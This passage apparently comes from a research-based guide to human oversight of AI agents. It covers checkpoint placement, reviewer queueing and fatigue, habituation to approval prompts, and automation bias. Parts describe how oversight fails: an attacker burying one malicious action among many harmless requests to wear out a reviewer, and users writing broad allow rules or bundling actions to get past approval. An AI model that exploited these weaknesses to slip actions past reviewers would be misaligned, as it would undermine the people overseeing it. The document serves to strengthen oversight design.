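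The model also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that an error spoils every later step, and that the reviewer doesn't know the task well enough to go straight to the likely error. The last assumption didn't hold for two experienced Overcooked players, who did go straight to it. These assumptions suit a long chain of similar operations better than a task like drafting a report, where a weak paragraph on page 2 may not affect page 5.

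Finally, the model accounts only for time. It treats a wrong file name and an email sent to the wrong client the same if they take equally long to redo, even though nobody can take back the email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and that designers consider requiring checks on high-stakes actions regardless of how accurate the agent seems. For an irreversible step, the expected-loss rule is a better guide than the recurrence.

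### Even spacing

A designer who knows nothing about which steps are likely to fail might space the checks evenly. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves that this is the best spacing for one purpose, working out afterwards which step caused a fault.

When a factory tests only its finished products, each later step makes it harder to tell which earlier step caused the defects. In Emadi's model, the evidence about a step is multiplied by a constant η, which is less than 1, at every step until the next inspection. The number of products the factory must test therefore grows with 1/η*ᴸ*, where *L* is the longest run of steps without an inspection. If η is 0.85, cutting the longest run from 50 steps to 25 reduces the minimum data needed for the hardest step by a factor of about 58.

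By the theorem, the longest run with *m* inspections among *H* steps, plus one at the end, can't be shorter than *H*/(*m* + 1), rounded up. This is because the inspections divide the process into *m* + 1 stretches, and at least one stretch must be at least as long as the average. Nearly even spacing achieves this minimum. With ten steps and two intermediate inspections, it puts them after steps 3 and 6, as in the example above.

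The match is encouraging, but the two calculations minimise different things. Emadi's result concerns the worst case for tracing a fault to its source, and does not show that even spacing lets the fewest errors through. It also depends on evidence fading at the same rate at every step. When the rate varies, Emadi shows that the designer needs the fewest inspections by placing each one as far after the previous one as the available data allow. This puts inspections closer together where evidence fades quickly.

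### Checking at handoffs

Evidence can disappear especially quickly when one agent hands its work to another. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated ratios and changes, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions.

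In one illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a percentage increase from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply problems. The reviewer, who has no access to the filings, approves the result as sound analysis. An AI judge that was not given the right answers detected 72 per cent of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 51 per cent in the final report.

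Singh and Pawar then compared automated checks at every handoff with the same kind of check at the end. Both checked numbers against known correct values, and the handoff checks also gave the next agent instructions on what to change.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
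| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Most of the benefit came from the check at the first handoff, which caught 75.4 per cent of the errors. Checks at all three handoffs together caught 76.9 per cent.

The gap between 58.4 and 16.2 per cent overstates the weakness of a final check. The one tested could detect an error but not correct it, whereas a person who finds an error in a finished report can send it back. The check at the first handoff also had an advantage, because Singh and Pawar planted every error just before it. The decline in the judge's detection rate is better evidence that late checks are harder, since it doesn't depend on whether a check could correct errors. The lower quality score came mainly from cases where a check removed a wrong figure and the next agent failed to replace it with the right one.

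Neither Emadi nor Singh and Pawar tested human reviewers. The automated checks took less than a second in total and had the correct answers to compare against, but a person checking three handoffs would need time to read, and people's attention declines over many requests. A company with reliable source data can probably run an automatic comparison at every handoff. Using a person makes more sense where no reference exists, preferably before the system summarizes the raw facts.

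### Early questions and last-moment checks

Other evidence favours checking early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. The typical error entered 18 per cent of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. An AI model did the tracing, so the percentages may be imprecise. The sample also excludes successful runs, in which agents may recover from many early errors.

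How early an agent should ask for information depends on what it doesn't know. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at set points during the run. On one set of tasks, agents with no clear goal had a success score of 0.40, measured as the chance of at least one success in three attempts. Supplying the goal 10 per cent of the way through raised the score to 0.78, almost as good as having it from the start. Supplying it at 30 per cent raised the score to only 0.50, and by 70 per cent it no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent. Agents could partly work them out by exploring, and an answer still helped a little at the halfway point.

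The researchers inserted the answers automatically, so these figures exclude the time a person would take to reply. They also tested whether agents asked at good moments on their own. Across 300 sessions with three models that are now about a year old, one model asked in 52 per cent of sessions, another in 23 per cent and the third never. The two that asked did so, on average, around the middle of the run, which is far too late for questions about the goal. Newer models may do better, but designers would be wise to schedule those questions before work begins.

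Early checks can't catch a harmful detail that appears only on the last screen. *SEAM* (2026) tested asking an agent, just before it committed to a booking, whether to submit or stop. The experiment replayed runs up to the review page, then either asked the question or let the agent continue. Asking cut harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and reduced the completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points. When the evidence of harm was on the review page itself, harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. Because the agent answered the question itself, the experiment doesn't show how well a person would do, but it supports placing a check after the evidence is visible and before the action happens.

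### Plans, rules and single actions

A reviewer can approve a whole plan, write a rule for a class of actions, or decide on each action as it comes. Reviewing plans seems attractive because one decision covers many steps, and people reject plans more often than individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent rejected 39 per cent of plans and only 3 per cent of requests to approve an action.

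These figures don't prove that plan review catches more errors. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer a different design, and sending it back is a normal way to ask for a revision. Plans may also need changing more often than single commands do. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, users could stop every dangerous one while rejecting only 3 per cent of commands. A fair comparison would require planting the same error in a plan and in an action request, then counting how many people noticed it in each. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in action requests, but reports no equivalent test for plans.

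Rejection rates also vary between systems. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) cite another programming agent whose users approved 82 per cent of its plans. Of the ten software practitioners they interviewed, six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some reasoned that they could inspect the finished code, which is sensible if the work is reversible. But one said reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another described a plan that depended on a network connection the company didn't allow. The restriction was recorded only in another team's documentation, so even a careful reader of the plan might have missed the problem.

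Felder and colleagues built a tool that lets developers challenge a plan's assumptions and add tests that the finished work must pass. In a trial with 16 developers, people using it made more comments about what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control but took longer. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an earlier experiment with 248 people and an older model, found that involving people in planning and execution could fix errors. However, plausible plans also led people to trust the agent when it was wrong, and in some tasks people's changes made the plan worse. Agents also frequently depart from their plans, according to research that Felder and colleagues cite, so approving a good plan isn't enough.

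A plan and an action request reveal different mistakes. The plan "archive contracts older than five years" lets the manager see that the rule is wrong for a ten-year lease. A request to archive 60 named files might let the manager spot a lease the agent misdated, which no plan written beforehand would show.

Standing rules could avoid both kinds of review, but most of the rules people wrote in Yan's 113-person experiment required the system to ask them. After adjustment, the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among rule writers than among people who decided every case (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). When asked about an unwanted action, rule writers approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the other group.

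Having too many requests to review can't easily explain this, because the rule writers saw about 11 each and the other group saw 18. Part of the gap in approvals may come from selection, since people who chose "never" blocked some actions without seeing a request. But selection doesn't explain the overall result, which counts those blocked actions too. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's experiment can't show that. Participants felt similarly in control whichever system they used, so reviewers' sense of control is a poor guide to how much they stop.

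The assignment was only partly random. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone because it had too few. These later recruits don't seem to have produced the result. Among people recruited earlier, the difference was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of them had written rules and the interval ran from 9.8 to 40.2.

Programmers make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of its command-line program had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. Such a rule settles decisions in advance, but its author probably had only a few harmless scripts in mind. A useful rule has to be narrow enough that its author would give the same answer in every case it covers,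 such as "never delete anything in the legal folder" or "allow payments under £50 to existing suppliers".

### A procedure for choosing the points

Designers have few published examples to copy. For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, and only six gave clear information on where checkpoints go. The order below starts with the decisions that matter most, then turns to how far apart to space checkpoints.

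1. List the steps and mark any that people can't undo or that affect somebody outside the job. Put a consent point immediately before each of these, while the reviewer can see exactly what will happen. On the shared drive, these include permanent deletion and sending a folder to a client. If there are too many, redesign the process so that more of them are reversible, for example by moving files to an archive first.

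2. Let harmless steps run. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read logs and edit files in the user's own workspace without approval. They need approval for riskier changes elsewhere and for every submission of a computing job, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands.

3. Settle the goal before the agent starts. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) suggests that the agent list likely milestones and ambiguities in advance and agree with the user which ones deserve a check-in. The manager could decide at this point whether "old" means five years or ten. The agent can also prepare for a later question while it waits, perhaps by counting how many files each answer would affect.

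4. Write rules for decisions that have the same answer every time, and try them on a record of past actions. If most of those actions still come back as "ask", the rules have saved little, and narrower categories may help. If a rule would have allowed something the manager regrets, it is too broad.

5. Find the places where the work changes form, such as when an agent turns a set of contracts into a summary or passes figures to another agent. Check the facts before that happens, automatically if there is something reliable to compare them with.

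6. Space the remaining checks. With records of how often each kind of step fails and how long people take to review it, the designer can use the recurrence. Without them, even spacing is a reasonable start, with an extra check early on because an early error can spoil more work. After renaming the first ten files, for instance, the agent could show them to the manager before it renames the other thousand.

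7. Test each point against the expected-loss rule and the time budget. Remove a check if it costs more than it saves, and move it earlier if the reviewer couldn't answer in time. Recalculate when the agent or the task changes, since a schedule designed for an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time will interrupt people far too often once it is right 99 per cent of the time. Keep the consent points from the first step even then, unless the action has become reversible or the possible loss has become small.

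## Scheduling the people who decide

A checkpoint that passes every test when tested in isolation can still fail because the reviewer is busy with requests from elsewhere. An office manager who supervises one agent may answer within a minute. If the company adds twenty more agents and sends all their requests to the same manager, some requests will time out before the manager opens them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it covers.

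### How long a request waits

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats a reviewer much like a till in a shop. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that come in per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number a reviewer can finish per hour without a break. Utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. With one reviewer, the average time a request waits before its review starts is

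*W*q = ρ/(μ − λ)

The formula comes from counting the requests ahead. A new request has an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including the one under review, and each takes 1/μ hours.

Suppose ten requests arrive each hour and a review takes five minutes on average, so the reviewer can handle twelve an hour (μ = 12) and utilisation is 83 per cent. On average, a new request has five others ahead of it and waits 25 minutes. At eleven requests an hour, it has eleven ahead of it and waits 55 minutes. At twelve, the queue grows without limit. At ten requests an hour, the reviewer is free for an average of ten minutes in every hour, but can't save free time from a quiet spell for when four requests arrive together.

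Besanson uses a standard formula for the average wait when several reviewers share one queue. It divides the chance that all of them are busy by their spare capacity. Two reviewers facing ten requests an hour are both busy 24.5 per cent of the time and could handle 14 more an hour, so the average wait is 0.245 ÷ 14 hours, or about one minute. If each reviewer kept a separate queue, the average wait would be 3.6 minutes, because one could be idle while requests piled up for the other.

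| Requests per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait | Still in the queue after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 42% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| 10 | 1 | 83% | 25 minutes | 60% |
| 11 | 1 | 92% | 55 minutes | 78% |
| 10 | 2, one queue | 42% | 1 minute | 2% |

These figures assume that requests arrive at random and independently, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and that reviewers take requests in order and have no other work. They are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts the morning with an empty queue will do better for several hours. Real agents may do worse, since a single problem such as an expired password could make all twenty ask for help at once.

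Besanson's test is whether people can still undo the action. Files that stay in the trash for thirty days easily pass, even with a 55-minute queue. A purchase order that the system refuses after ten minutes fails, since the average wait is 25 minutes even at ten requests an hour. The test should also include the time the review takes. With two reviewers, about 19 per cent of requests would still have no decision after ten minutes, mostly because some reviews alone take longer than that.

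A company therefore has to choose its escalation rule and its staffing together. Besanson suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it proposes fewer actions that need a reviewer, and argues that halving the requests can help a saturated queue more than hiring. That is plausible for a team of ten considering an eleventh reviewer. But with one reviewer, halving the requests cuts the wait from 25 minutes to 3.6, while hiring a second reviewer cuts it to one minute but adds a salary.

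### When accuracy falls with the load

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable after many reviews, whereas in queueing formulas review quality stays constant through the day. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions, most chosen to be difficult, as safe, needing approval, or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the system sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

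When a system escalates more actions to a reviewer, fewer dangerous ones go ahead without review, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviews before accuracy starts to fall | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
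| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The language model's risk scores were measured, but the peak in safety results from an assumed decline in the reviewer. People do pay less attention to repeated requests, but nobody fitted this curve to data from real reviewers. The paper also reports only moderate agreement about which actions are risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model playing three different reviewers made those judgements, so they are weak evidence of how much people would disagree.

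The model also supports hiring more reviewers. In the model, three people who can each handle 50 reviews reliably could check all 125 actions and miss nothing. Escalating fewer actions is the best policy only if the company can't reliably review them all.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious system that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let the malicious one through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless requests. A system that escalated 26 per cent resisted the attack until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless requests.

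Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, keep the reviewer's accuracy fixed and ask how the threshold should change during the day. They prove that the best policy escalates fewer cases as the backlog grows, because each new request delays those behind it. In the expected-loss rule, this delay belongs in *c*, the cost of asking. If the delay raises *c* from £20 to £50, the threshold for sending an invoice to the reviewer who catches 90 per cent of wrong payments rises from a 0.26 per cent chance of error to 0.59 per cent. The threshold should fall again when the software becomes less reliable, if the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion.

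A policy like this needs a limit, or an attacker could fill the queue until a dangerous payment no longer qualified for review. Wang and Rachev cap the risk that the system may accept without human review. If cases above that cap arrive faster in the long run than reviewers can handle them, no threshold can control both the risk and the queue. The company then has to hire reviewers or turn work away.

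A reviewer whose average workload is within capacity can still fall behind on a bad day. Suppose a reviewer who can handle 12 invoices an hour normally receives 6, but receives 15 when the software is misreading a new invoice format. If that happens a quarter of the time, the average is 8.25 an hour, well within capacity. But over eight hours of misreading, the queue grows to 24 invoices, or two hours of work, just when the software is making the most mistakes.

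### Faster drafts and longer queues

AI can also lengthen a queue while saving time on the average task. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, consider people who either do a task by hand or check a draft that an AI produced. Most drafts need only a quick check, but an error that the reviewer misses comes back later as a long repair. Their formula for the wait allows for this variation:

*W*q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time

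Here *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. When *v* is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula for one reviewer. If every review took exactly five minutes, *v* would be zero and the 25-minute wait would halve. If nine reviews in ten took 3 minutes and the tenth took 23, the average would still be five minutes, but the wait would be about 30.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, checking takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of tasks come back for repairs that average more than two hours. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but *v* rises from 0.10 to 1.25. The table applies their formula at two arrival rates.

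| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, with AI | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes | 93 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes | 357 minutes | 238 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour and shortens it when more arrive, because a team close to its limit benefits more from a saving in average time. The paper emphasises the wait before work starts, but the result is less alarming when the work itself is included, since at the quieter rate the longer wait only cancels out the time AI saves on the work. If errors were rarer or quicker to fix, AI would be faster at both rates.

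The model also predicts that reviewers will check less when they are busy, even if they are neither tired nor careless. Checking one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total losses skips more checks. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, the chance of error at which checking became worthwhile rose from 11 to 33 per cent. These results come from calculations and simulations with chosen numbers, not from observing a real team. A company can test the main claim on its own work by recording the total time people spend on each task, including repairs made weeks later.

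### When to interrupt

Reviewers usually have other work, and a badly timed request can damage it. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit whose preflight checklist was interrupted by new taxiing instructions from air traffic control. The crew never went back to the checklist, and they took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

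McFarlane compared four ways of timing interruptions. Thirty-six volunteers played a computer game in which they caught people jumping from a building. During each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 80 short matching questions arrived while the game kept running. Under immediate interruption, a question replaced the game on the screen at once. Under negotiated interruption, a brief flash announced the question and the player chose when to answer. Under mediated interruption, the computer held questions until few jumpers were on the screen, unless too many questions had built up. Under scheduled interruption, it presented them every 25 seconds.

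| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Catching jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Answering questions correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Answering promptly | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Leaving no question unanswered | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Switching between tasks least often | Scheduled | Immediate |

McFarlane recommends negotiated interruption unless small differences in promptness are critical. This approach has a serious weakness for approvals, because a reviewer who can always postpone a request may postpone it past the deadline. The poor result for scheduled interruption may not apply to office work, because a manager who reads approvals at a set time seldom faces the pressure that players did in the experiment. About seven questions had built up by each switch, and players had to answer them all while people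 they couldn't see kept falling.

Under bounded deferral, the system holds an alert while the person is busy and delivers it when they become free or after a fixed maximum delay, whichever comes first. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) treats the choice of delay as a decision problem.

Delaying alerts by a few minutes may be enough to avoid most interruptions of busy people. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani) examined three days of computer activity from 113 people at Microsoft, who had each written rules for when they counted as busy. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within two minutes. The study then used a week of email for two employees to calculate the effect of delaying alerts by up to four minutes. Alerts during busy spells would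 have fallen from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. These reductions are estimates, because neither employee worked with the delays in place.

The maximum delay before a review starts has to leave time for everything that follows. If an action can wait ten minutes and the review takes five, a two-minute delay leaves three minutes to spare. A surgeon or a pilot may be busy for much longer than two minutes, so requests sent to them need another reviewer or an earlier decision.

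### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once. The simplest estimate uses the neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 25 minutes between requests and then needs a five-minute review, its fan-out, the number of such agents one person can handle, is 25 ÷ 5 + 1, or six. Six agents would keep the reviewer busy every minute if their requests were evenly spaced. If the requests come at random moments, agents wait an average of about seven minutes for a review to start, according to a queueing model for a fixed number of agents.

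*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that fan-out estimates must include waiting. Adding the seven-minute wait for six agents to the interaction time gives 25 ÷ 12 + 1, or about three agents. But three agents would wait less than six do, so the calculation must be repeated with a shorter wait. With four agents, the wait is about 3.2 minutes and the formula gives four, so four is a more realistic estimate than six.

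Machines also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell call this a loss of situation awareness, and it caused most of the delay in their study of simulated unmanned aircraft. Including all the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one operator could handle by up to 67 per cent. The prediction fell by 36 per cent even when the operator had only a veto, so a veto saves the operator less attention than it appears to.

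Alerts can notify a reviewer when an agent is waiting, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on without asking. Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, which a reviewer can do by approving everything. It becomes misleading as agents work alone for longer. If an agent works for four hours between five-minute reviews, the fan-out is 49, but few people could understand four hours of an agent's work in five minutes.

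### Choices for the manager

The simplest change is to batch requests, so that the reviewer handles the ten from each hour together. The reviewer is interrupted once instead of ten times and may get through similar requests faster side by side. But on average, a request waits half an hour for the batch to start and another 22 minutes for its turn, so batching suits requests that can wait, such as invoices due next month. It has failed if requests expire before anyone opens the batch, or if the reviewer spends far less time on the last few requests than on similar ones at the start.

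Priorities reduce the wait for some requests by lengthening it for others. Suppose two of the ten hourly requests are urgent and go to the front of the queue, but the reviewer always finishes the request already open. Urgent requests then wait 5 minutes on average and the rest wait 30. If people learn to mark eight of the ten as urgent, those wait 12.5 minutes on average and the other two wait 75. The overall average is 25 minutes in both cases. A rising share of urgent requests is the first sign of failure, and the age of the oldest ordinary request is another. Letting the time budget determine the priority helps, because nobody can then jump the queue by choosing a label.

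Shifts should match when requests arrive, which may be outside office hours. A reviewer who can handle twelve requests an hour and receives ten can clear only two an hour from a backlog. If nobody covers a one-hour lunch break, ten requests build up and take five hours to clear. A second person for that one hour would prevent most of the afternoon's delay. If each shift starts with a longer queue than the one before, or if waits peak at the same time every day, the rota doesn't match the workload, though a daily average can hide both patterns.

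The manager can also limit how fast the agents work. Suppose they must stop whenever three requests are open, including the one under review. In the ten-request example, the average wait falls from 25 minutes to about four, but the agents are stopped 19 per cent of the time and the reviewer handles about eight requests an hour instead of ten. This is often worthwhile for work that can wait, because the delay occurs before the agent acts and nobody has to rush. If the number of open requests is nearly always at the limit, the company has too few reviewers or is sending too much for review. A sudden fall in requests is more worrying if the agents are doing as much as before. Their users may have written broad "allow" rules or bundled many actions into one request to get the agents working again.

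## Keeping reviewers attentive and testing whether they are

A reviewer with a short queue and plenty of time can still approve the wrong action. An office manager may click "Allow" out of habit, or believe the agent's label "duplicate" without opening the file. Someone who has been in meetings all morning may no longer know what the agent is working on. After thousands of harmless deletions, even a careful manager may overlook the one signed contract in a list of 300 files. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another. Each lowers *d*, the term in the expected-loss rule for the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action.

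### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested how well people read approval prompts in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

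The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, a program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by each alone, and by neither.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
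| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, people stopped six, or about 5 per cent. A company that adds human review after such a check will therefore probably see a detection rate nearer 5 per cent than 13.6 per cent. The commands that the software misses seem to be hard for people to catch too, as were the cancers in mammograms that AI rated as low risk.

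About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This suggests habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. If people who click through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, repetition doesn't explain the whole difference.

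The testers also weren't working on their own projects. They would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. Developers protecting their own work might read more carefully, although a deadline could make them read less. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default. It published no figure for how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check can catch every harmful command by blocking everything. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they seem unlikely to account for a difference of 800 commands to six.

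The company's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. It had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Such harm appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

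### Approval rates among code reviewers

If habituation affects ordinary work, reviewers should become more lenient as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first tenth and the last. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

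The reviewers may have been right to approve more. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code improved. They argue that fewer comments point to habituation, because a reviewer who had only learned to trust the agent would inspect its work as closely as before. That argument is weak, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts somewhat against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. Reviewers' behavior changed, but the study can't show that they let more errors through.

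People who review one thing carefully may not review everything carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the code, so even a careful code review could miss it. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, which suggests that warnings alone won't help much.

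### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias can affect a reviewer on the first day, before any habit has formed. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
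|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a manager who tested them only on those cases would have found no reason to prefer the experienced radiologists. Experience helped people reject wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The radiologists may have been less careful than they are at work because their mistakes in this experiment harmed no patients.

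### Losing track of what the system is doing

A reviewer who hasn't followed the work may be unable to tell a sensible action from a bad one. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide for themselves. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost understanding because they had gone from working things out to passively receiving answers.

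Bainbridge predicted that automation would leave people less able to take over, and later experiments mostly support this. In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation improved performance while the machine worked and worsened it when the machine failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and they defend the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

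The meta-analysis measured this with rank correlations, where +1 means performance always rose with the degree of automation and −1 means it always fell. The average was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when people had to take over. In experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90, although very few experiments contributed to the last figure. A company that expects staff to take over from an agent is probably safer letting the agent find and sort the evidence while people keep making some of the choices.

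Most of the participants in those experiments were students, so the effect might not hold for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues object that the study didn't test what happens when the automation itself fails, because a valve in the plant failed while the software helping the operators kept working. They add that each condition had only eight crews and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

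The objection about the valve is strong, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs in real plants, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex plant from such experiments. A company would do better to run a failure drill with its own staff than to rely on either side.

When automation frees people's attention, they can also spend it on other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who did other things in an automated car were less aware of their situation than people driving manually. The office manager who answers email while the agent works is in a similar position.

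### Missing what hardly ever happens

People also miss things because those things are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replied in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it too soon. When the researchers let them correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Two years later, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that with more realistic images of bags, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button therefore helps with some misses, but only if the reviewer notices the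 mistake.

The best workplace evidence comes from breast screening. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an American hospital, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

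Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that the rarity of targets changes how much evidence people want before they report one, but leaves their ability to recognize targets largely intact. Telling people to concentrate therefore doesn't address the problem. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback did work, and the benefit carried over to periods when targets were rare again. Nobody has shown that the same training works for approval prompts, which people read rather than search, but it would be easy to try.

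### Checking the wrong thing

An attentive reviewer may still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the hidden defects in the agent's code all got past the tests supplied with the task. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

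People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
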